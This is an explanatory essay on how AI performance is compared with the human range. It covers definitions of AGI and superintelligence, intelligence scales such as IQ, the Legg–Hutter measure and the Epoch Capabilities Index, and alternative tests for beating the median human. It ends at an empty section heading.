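# Whether AI can surpass the median human, and how far above human ability machines can go

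## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers usually assess artificial intelligence (AI) by giving a machine and a group of people the same task, comparing their scores, and describing the machine as below, at or above human level. But people differ widely on most tasks, so "human level" covers a range. Even the best people may not have come close to the limit of what is possible.

The first question is whether AI can surpass the median human, the person at the 50th percentile of a stated population on a stated task. The second is how much better than the best human a machine could become. Answering one does not answer the other. AI might overtake most people at diagnosing illness but stop improving before it matches good doctors. Or it might overtake the best doctors but improve little after that, because symptoms and test results contain limited information.

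### Five reference points

Five levels of performance recur in this debate. Draughts (checkers in the United States) illustrates them well because its rules are simple, people play it at every level of skill, and researchers have worked out what perfect play looks like.

| Reference point | Meaning | In draughts |
|---|---|---|
| Median human | The person at the 50th percentile of a named population | An adult who knows the rules but rarely plays |
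| Trained professional | Someone who does the task for a living, or has equivalent training | A regular tournament player |
| Best human | The strongest single performer | The world champion |
| Large group of experts | The best that many well-coordinated specialists could achieve together | Dozens of masters who analyse each position for days |
| Ceiling | The best performance any system could reach, given the rules, the available information and physical limits | Perfect play |

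The human range is the span from the weakest ordinary performers to the best human, and "superhuman" means better than the best human at a stated task. Draughts programs have crossed this whole range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), from a project that collects evidence on AI progress, dates beginner-level play to between about 1956 and 1961, superhuman play to 1994 and perfect play to 2007.

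The median depends on the reference population, the group of people used for comparison. A game-playing program could be much better than the median adult and still lose badly to the median tournament player. A human baseline, the score a group of people obtained on the same test as the AI, also depends on who is measured. Crowd workers paid by the hour and practising specialists will give very different baselines.

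*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), ranks a large, well-coordinated group above the best human. It measures the group by the best result it could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. By this definition, the group never falls below the individual, although a committee can perform worse than its strongest member in practice.

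The distances between the points vary from task to task and are sometimes zero. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the ordinary player, the champion and the ceiling are all at the same point. The points are far apart in draughts, and nobody knows where the ceiling is in mathematical research.

### Three meanings of "gap"

People who argue about whether the gap between ordinary and outstanding ability is large may be judging it by the difference in performance, the work needed to build a machine that closes it, or its effect on the world.

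Performance is the most obvious meaning, but it needs a unit. Chess has the Elo rating, which is computed from results against other players. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts beginners at around 800 and the world champion at around 2800. Under the Elo formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, so a player 2,000 points behind can expect roughly one point in 100,000 games. By the same page's figures, the fastest sprinters cover 100 metres only about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and over a mile the ratio is about four. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. Elo points, running speeds and contest marks cannot be converted into one another, so a claim that the human range is "wide" or "narrow" means very little without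 a specified task and scale.

The second meaning is development effort. A rough measure of it is crossing time, which is how long AI takes to go from a lower human level to a higher one on the same task. AI Impacts (2020) found that computers needed about three years to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Chess programs took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman. These figures are not directly comparable, because the chess figure extends past the world champion while the ImageNet figure stops at a trained person. Calendar time is also an imperfect measure of effort, since a field can attract ten researchers in one decade and ten thousand in the next. Even so, a difference this large suggests that development effort cannot be reliably inferred from performance.

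Outcomes are a third matter. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe that AI beats people on a growing list of benchmarks (standard tests), while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They offer several reasons: test designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their systems specifically to do well on the tests. So the three, who work at the research group Epoch AI, gave leading models the group's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards they apply to staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

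In other cases, a difference in ability can determine the whole result. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, points out that the median human could not have invented general relativity and could not usefully contribute to the major open problems of mathematics. On such tasks, someone with half the necessary ability may achieve nothing, rather than half the result.

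### AGI and superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good's definition requires a machine to surpass the best human at every intellectual activity, but a machine that surpassed people at designing machines would be enough to start the process, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

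The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern term its standard definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that performs far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). "Virtually all" is slightly less strict than Good's "all", and the definition doesn't specify which humans set the standard. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom described a machine that first matches an individual human baseline, later matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally far exceeds it.

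In a June 2026 DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Beyond both they place "universal AI", a mathematical ideal that no computer can fully run. The gap between AGI and ASI is wide, and they concede that a system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

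Other writers define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a more demanding standard than the median of all adults. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used the term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, for example in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a still higher threshold, the combined ability of large collections of top experts, and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. People can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agree about everything the machines can do. DeepMind's definition is the one that fits the question of whether AI can surpass the median human.

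Superintelligence also has a definition that uses the human range itself as a measuring rod. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an ASI stands twice as far above the best humans as the best humans stand above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group spells out the arithmetic for a narrower case, a superintelligent AI researcher. It imagines drawing endlessly many people from the process that produced the real research staff, asks what percentile the AI would occupy among them, and converts that percentile into standard deviations (s) above the median. The condition is then:

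s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median human)]

If the best researcher is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI must reach about 9.3 standard deviations, a level expected roughly once in 10^20 random draws. The definition is usefully explicit, and it sets a higher bar where human ability varies more. It also assumes that performance can go that far above the best humans. No machine could qualify on a task where the best people already perform close to the maximum.

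### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now far above the median adult on many measured tasks and above the best humans on some. Genewein and colleagues list examples including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), both models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Results can also depend heavily on the test conditions. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with unstated rules, but only with a special setup. Many writers call this uneven ability profile, far above people at some tasks and below them at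 others, "jagged", and Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it "strange intelligence". Whether AI has passed the median human therefore depends on the task.

### Why the width of the human range matters

Forecasters care about the human range because AI has to cross it, and is useful but limited while it does. A system that can do the work of an ordinary person is worth a great deal of money, but until it can match the best experts, people can still check and correct most of what it does.

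Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long AI would take to get from normal human level to Einstein's level. Board-game programs had taken decades to get from beginner to champion. If general AI behaved like them, she argued, it would take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. The contrary view, illustrated by a well-known diagram that puts the "village idiot" almost beside Einstein, is that all humans are so close in ability that AI will pass through the whole human range almost at once. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) describes this as AI never spending years "employable but cognitively limited", and rejects the idea.

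The width of the range matters partly for safety. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes it as the interval between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human survival. A long interval lets researchers test methods for controlling AI on weaker systems, see where they fail, and fix them. If the interval is short, the first serious failure might come from a system already too capable for anyone to correct.

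A forecast of when AI will surpass humans needs both the width of the human range and the speed at which AI moves through it. The AI Futures Project model uses both for "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. One input measures width as the ratio between the value that top and median researchers get from each experiment they select. Another is how quickly AI improves at research taste, which the group estimated from how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. The two inputs help determine whether AI that improves itself speeds up or slows down. With the group's central estimates from December 2025, and counting gains in research taste alone, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster instead.

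By November 2026 the forecasts had moved sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to an estimate from the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. The update attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI and kept only the simulations that matched it. The median dates in these simulations were September 2026 for AI with the research taste of a median researcher and February 2027 for AI that could replace the best human researchers. This implies that AI would cross the human range in about five months, compared with decades in chess. Requiring the simulations to also match the pace of progress in May 2026 made the predictions slower, and the group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect AI that could replace the best researchers in 2027 unless developers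 deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% for so large an acceleration by November.

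## Whether intelligence can be placed on a single scale

The diagram that puts the village idiot almost beside Einstein shows minds as points on a line. Drawing intelligence this way involves three claims that people often confuse. The first is that minds can be ordered, so that of any two, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. The second is that the gaps between minds have sizes, so one gap could be twice as large as another. The third is that intelligence is continuous, so between any two levels there is room for another.

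One of these claims can be true without the others. Finishing places in a race show the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, since the winner may lead by a second or a minute. Finishing times show both. Goals in football come in equal steps with nothing in between. Calling one mind "twice as intelligent" as another also requires a true zero. Lewis (2026) uses temperature to explain why in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

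### What IQ measures

IQ supports the claim that intelligence can be ordered on a single scale, at least among people. A classical IQ test ranks everyone by total marks, converts each rank into a percentile, and maps that percentile onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores higher than 84% of people gets 115, and someone above about 97.7% gets 130. These scores predict academic achievement and job performance fairly well.

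The distances between IQ scores come from fitting people's ranks to a bell curve. If the top scorer had answered twice as many questions correctly, her rank and IQ would be the same. Lewis points out that the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only because the scale defines them as equal. An IQ of 145 means that roughly one person in 740 scores as high, but it doesn't measure how much better that person thinks.

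IQ also can't measure ability beyond the best human's, because it is based on rank, and ranking first among eight billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195. The AI Futures Project avoids this limit in its definition of a superintelligent AI researcher by imagining endlessly many extra people, but its standard deviations still express how rare such a person would be. In addition, IQ has been validated only in humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that performance on IQ puzzles may correlate with wider abilities in humans, but language models already score above the human average on such tests, and nobody concludes from this alone that they have human-level general intelligence.

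### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to build a scale for every possible mind. They condensed dozens of definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a numerical reward. Chess, for example, is an environment that rewards winning.

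The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is a weighted sum over all environments μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- E contains every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could describe, provided its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, known as the reference machine.
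- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

The environments must be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They note that IQ tests rely on the same principle. A sensible person continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next number.

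*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost completely on performance in simple environments, those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex.

The score produces some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

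AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K in general. AIXI has the best weighted average across environments, but it does not do best in every one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since agents that start with knowledge of Earth would do better here.

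Legg and Hutter could not say where humans fall on this scale. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. The scale has a defined maximum, but nobody has located the median human or the best human on it.

### How the weights decide the ranking

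An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a general learner and a chess specialist.

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one action | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternate two actions | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Win at chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

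The learner scores 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.0125 = 0.6125, and the specialist scores 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.275. Reversing the weights, so that chess gets 1/2 and repeating one action gets 1/8, lowers the learner's score to 0.3125 and raises the specialist's to 0.575. The specialist now ranks higher, although neither agent has changed.

A different reference machine could cause such a reversal. The rules of chess take a fairly long program on an ordinary computer, but only a few bits on a computer with chess built in as a basic command. Switching machines provably changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million.

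Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. They considered an environment in which the action AIXI would choose first leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the measure then uses a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also proved that for every computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the highest possible. The paper concludes that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective" without a natural choice of machine.

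The result also affects whether the scale is continuous. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine on which an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first action, so no agent with a fixed first action can score between 0.001 and 0.999.

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine, and suggested allowing only simple ones. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a practical test that used random programs from a simple machine as environments. The test gave sensible results, which stayed qualitatively the same after small changes to the machine. They called this a single data point, but an encouraging one because it was the first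 machine they had tried. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding programs, and that it is easier to argue for a natural code than for a natural machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt favoured machines that other machines can easily simulate, but it failed because the calculation never converges on an answer. Requiring the machine to be close to some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

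Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score as a guide to what "more intelligent" means, not as a literal measurement. They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They mention the option of limiting the score to tasks of current and future human interest, although a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Limiting the score this way would make it more relevant, but its weights would then depend on human interests.

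### The case against any single number

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals across many environments. They conclude that no single number can capture it without arbitrary choices. To construct one, somebody has to divide cognition into types of task, weight each type, measure performance, and combine the results, and there are reasonable alternatives at every step. One model might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

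Even an ability as basic as vision is hard to place on a single scale of intelligence. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to automate it. A measure of general intelligence that omits vision ignores a large part of what human brains do, but including it requires deciding how much weight to give it relative to skills such as solving verbal puzzles.

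People also tend to measure intelligence with tasks that people are good at. Humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. Humans would rank lower on a list of tasks chosen to suit dolphins.

If this is right, even the idea of AI passing through human level is doubtful. On a single scale, an AI that goes from below human level to above it must at some point match humans, just as a climber who reaches a summit must pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

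Much of this case depends on how weakly abilities correlate, which researchers can measure. If a system that was good at one kind of task were usually good at the others, Model X and Model Y would give mostly the same results, and their arbitrary weights would matter little.

### The general factor in people and in AI models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, explained the pattern. Researchers estimate such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. For five tests, that sum would capture about a fifth of the variation if the tests were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

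*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human mental test scores. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95. This counts against the view that every composite is arbitrary, because test designers who made different choices still ranked people in nearly the same order.

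Researchers still dispute what causes the pattern. Spearman thought g was a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have linked it to processing speed or to a particular brain network. Others think each test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Another theory is that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. In these last two accounts, g summarises a person's abilities without causing them. Such a summary is enough to rank people, but it gives less reason than a common cause would to expect the same pattern in a machine. However, researchers have reported something like g in mice.

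AI models show the pattern, often more strongly than people. In a 2024 study that Krakauer cites, Ilić and Gignac found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer's own figure is 90% for 19 models on 5 benchmarks.

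These figures probably make AI models look more uniform than they are. The people psychologists test are largely independent of one another, but language models come out in sequence, each designed to improve on the last, and they learn from overlapping data. Early models do badly on nearly every test and later ones do well, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate in children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

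Comparing models of a similar age removes some of this effect. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The largest factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for step-by-step reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is only weak evidence that models were becoming more specialised.

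A general factor among people justifies ranking people, and one among language models justifies ranking models, but neither shows that people and models belong on the same scale. Lewis expects the correlations to be much weaker if models took IQ tests and people took AI benchmarks. The correlations are therefore an answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection within each group, but the objection still applies to comparisons between people and models.

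### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 AI benchmarks. Benchmarks in different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those in the same category (0.79). Epoch AI uses these correlations to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

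score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near 0%, a model at that difficulty scores 50%, and a model far above it scores near 100%. The slope determines how quickly scores climb in between. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model scores 73% when it is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. Progress from 88% to 95% is therefore the same one-unit gain as progress from 50% to 73%.

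A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The missing scores are tolerable because different benchmarks tested some of the same models. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, the method can compare A with C.

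The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius. The original study fixed them with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum and covers only AI models, although other researchers have since tried adding human tiers.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number does not fully describe a model's capabilities. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on that number explain about 81% of the variation on average. The errors show some differences between model families. Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image benchmark.

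Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which left out benchmarks created before 2023, found that the largest factor, a general one, captured about half of the variation in scores. A second factor, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

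The post offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, a single number would still describe past models well, but it would poorly predict the abilities of a new model whose developer had different priorities.

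### Whether the distances on the index mean anything

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that these distances are stipulated, much as they are for IQ. The S-shaped curve determines how many units a rise in score from 50% to 73% is worth, and other curves can fit the same scores equally well. Those curves would rank the models in nearly the same order but could change the distances between them.

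Lewis suspects that this has already affected an important finding. Capability on the ECI began to rise faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. But many new benchmarks also appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from testing models on what they had just become good at, though he calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

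Time horizons illustrate how much the choice of scale matters. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues found that equal steps in capability correspond to equal multiples of the time horizon, so steady progress in capability means exponential growth in the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719. Lewis observes that if minutes were the true unit of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. Few people believe this, but the data don't rule it out.

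### Which arguments need a real scale

Some arguments about AI and human ability only need to rank machines and people. A machine that reliably beats the best human at chess shows that the best human is not the limit there. The same reasoning sometimes extends to many tasks. If a machine beats the best human at every task on a list, it has the higher overall score under any set of positive weights, and Model X and Model Y give the same result. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine meets this condition by definition, because it surpasses people at all intellectual activities. When each side is ahead at some tasks, as is the case with AI today, the overall ranking depends on the weights.

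Calling intelligence a continuum requires somewhat more than being able to rank systems. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score to argue that intelligence rises smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms, so they see no need to define exactly where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. Their argument only requires that systems of intermediate ability be possible. Real systems may still improve unevenly, going from far below people to far above them on one task while hardly changing on another. Genewein and colleagues expect such uneven ability profiles.

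Any argument about the size of a gap needs units, whether it claims that the village idiot is close to Einstein compared with what lies above them both or that the human range is wide. Neither IQ nor the ECI can settle the matter, because modelling assumptions fix the distances between scores. Particular tasks have units with a meaning of their own, such as hours of work, error rates or the odds of winning a game, but a gap that is large in one unit is often small in another. Lewis gives the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who did not run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder than a typical professional. The best players can still be ahead by orders of magnitude in championships or lifetime earnings.

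## What it means for an AI to pass the median human

On a single task, an AI passes the median human by getting a higher score. Comparing them across many tasks also requires a rule for combining the results. Because AI is far ahead at some tasks and behind at others, the same system can pass the median human under one rule and fall short under another.

### Four tests

Suppose an AI and a group of people attempt the same tasks, and researchers note the median human score on each one. Any of four tests could then decide whether the AI has passed the median human:

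1. Average: the AI's average score across the tasks is higher than the average of the human medians.
2. Majority: the AI beats the human median on more than half of the tasks.
3. Every task: the AI beats the human median on all of them.
4. Any mix: the AI is better at every task than any combination of people. If abilities combine by averaging, this means beating the best human at each task.

Invented scores out of 100 show how the tests come apart.

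| | General knowledge | Writing | Programming | Visual puzzles | Household chores | Average | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median human | 50 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 90 | 60 | |
| Best human at each task | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 93.8 | |
| System A | 99 | 58 | 98 | 75 | 60 | 78 | Average |
| System B | 55 | 65 | 25 | 85 | 10 | 48 | Majority |
| System C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 85 | Average, majority, every task |
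| System D | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 97 | All four |

Any system that passes the any-mix test passes the other three, and any system that passes the every-task test also passes the average and majority tests. A system can pass either the average test or the majority test without passing the other. System A fails the majority test because it loses to the median human at three tasks out of five, but its huge leads in knowledge and programming are enough for it to pass the average test. System B passes the majority test by winning four tasks narrowly, but it does so badly at chores that it fails the average test.

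The result of the average test, like that of any single scale, depends on how the tasks are weighted. System A would fail if chores counted for 60% of the total and the other tasks for 10% each. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that claims of general intelligence are undefined until someone specifies the mix of tasks. It also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can turn a pass into a fail, if the change brings in tasks on which the system's performance collapses. A single such task can undo a pass on the every-task test, but replacing 1% of the tasks moves an average by at most one point out of 100, so a wide lead on the average test would survive.

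Google DeepMind researchers have used both middle tests. The definition of AGI that Genewein and colleagues adopt, roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks, is a majority test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the every-task test. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An AI and a large sample of people would attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and researchers would calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, but one with a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably fail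 at some things most people can do.

Each faculty score still combines many tasks, so an AI could be above the median in "reasoning" but below it in some kinds of reasoning. The proposal is also hard to carry out now. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Why a team can beat an AI that beats each of its members

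People rarely do complex work alone, which is the reason for the any-mix test. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build an economic model in which workers with different strengths form firms and compete with AI. Their main example has 14 workers with two task skills:

- Six coders have 9 for coding and 1 for writing.
- Six writers have 1 for coding and 9 for writing.
- Two coordinators have 1 for each, but they help other people work together.

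The work needs both skills, so a weakness in either holds back the result. The model captures this by measuring competence as the harmonic mean of coding skill c and writing skill w:

competence = 2 / (1/c + 1/w)

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 for both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI with 3 for both skills has a competence of 3. It outperforms each of the 14 people individually but performs worse than the mixed team, provided that it coordinates no better than they do. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of combined specialists "mosaic intelligence".

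They distinguish four kinds of advanced AI. "Minimal AGI" at least matches the average person's competence and ability to coordinate, so its definition is a version of the average test. "Supercompetent" AI exceeds every human at every task skill, as the any-mix test requires. "Supercooperative" AI coordinates so well that adding more copies always raises the output of each one. In the example, superintelligence is both supercompetent and supercooperative, and also coordinates better than any person. The scheme has no category for an AI that beats the median human at most tasks or at every task.

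In the general version of the model, a superintelligence has to exceed the whole set of average skills that human teams could reach, which is more than it needs to win. An AI scoring 6 in both skills would have a competence of 6, enough to beat the best mixed team, although any of the coders would still be better at coding.

The example also shows a problem with the phrase "median human". Eight of the 14 workers have a coding skill of 1, so the median coding skill is 1, and the median writing skill is 1 for the same reason. An AI with a skill of 1.5 in both beats both medians and passes the every-task test. But its competence is 1.5, while 12 of the 14 workers have a competence of 1.8. Because people specialise, someone who is at the median for every task may be much less capable than a typical worker. Using the mean doesn't solve this, because the workers' mean competence is about 1.69,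 so an AI that only just qualified as minimal AGI would still fall short of the median worker's 1.8.

### Who the median human is

Company definitions of AGI usually compare AI with "humans" without defining the term. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) point out that "humans" could mean the best human at each task, a person chosen at random, or an average over all humanity.

The choice of comparison group can change whether a model counts as above human level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, crowd workers scored 34.5%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the exam, estimates that top students, at the 95th percentile, would score 89.8%. A model that scores 60% is therefore far above the crowd workers but still far below the top students. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult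 science questions, specialists in the relevant field scored 81%, while people with or working towards a PhD in a different field scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

Crowd workers are a common choice because they are cheap and easy to recruit, but they aren't a random sample of adults, and their pay may give them little reason to try hard. *A Definition of AGI* instead compares AI with one well-educated adult, rather than with the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults. It tests ten areas of cognition, each worth at most 10% of the total. A high score in one area therefore can't make up for a deficit in another, as it can for System A, and a score of 100% requires proficiency in all ten. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories.

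A third option is to count only people who have the skill in question. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) measures English writing, for example, only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. It classifies an AI that reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks as "Competent AGI", and the next level, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile. The comparison group includes nearly all adults for everyday skills, but far fewer for rare ones. Most adults can't sight-read piano music, so an AI that could sight-read a nursery rhyme would beat the median adult but still be far below the median pianist.

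Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the US). Morris, Dafoe and Legg worked on both this proposal and the earlier levels. The median for rare skills is much lower in the newer population. This population is also closer to the everyday meaning of "median human", although it leaves out the many adults who never finished secondary school.

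### Rescaling scores to the whole world

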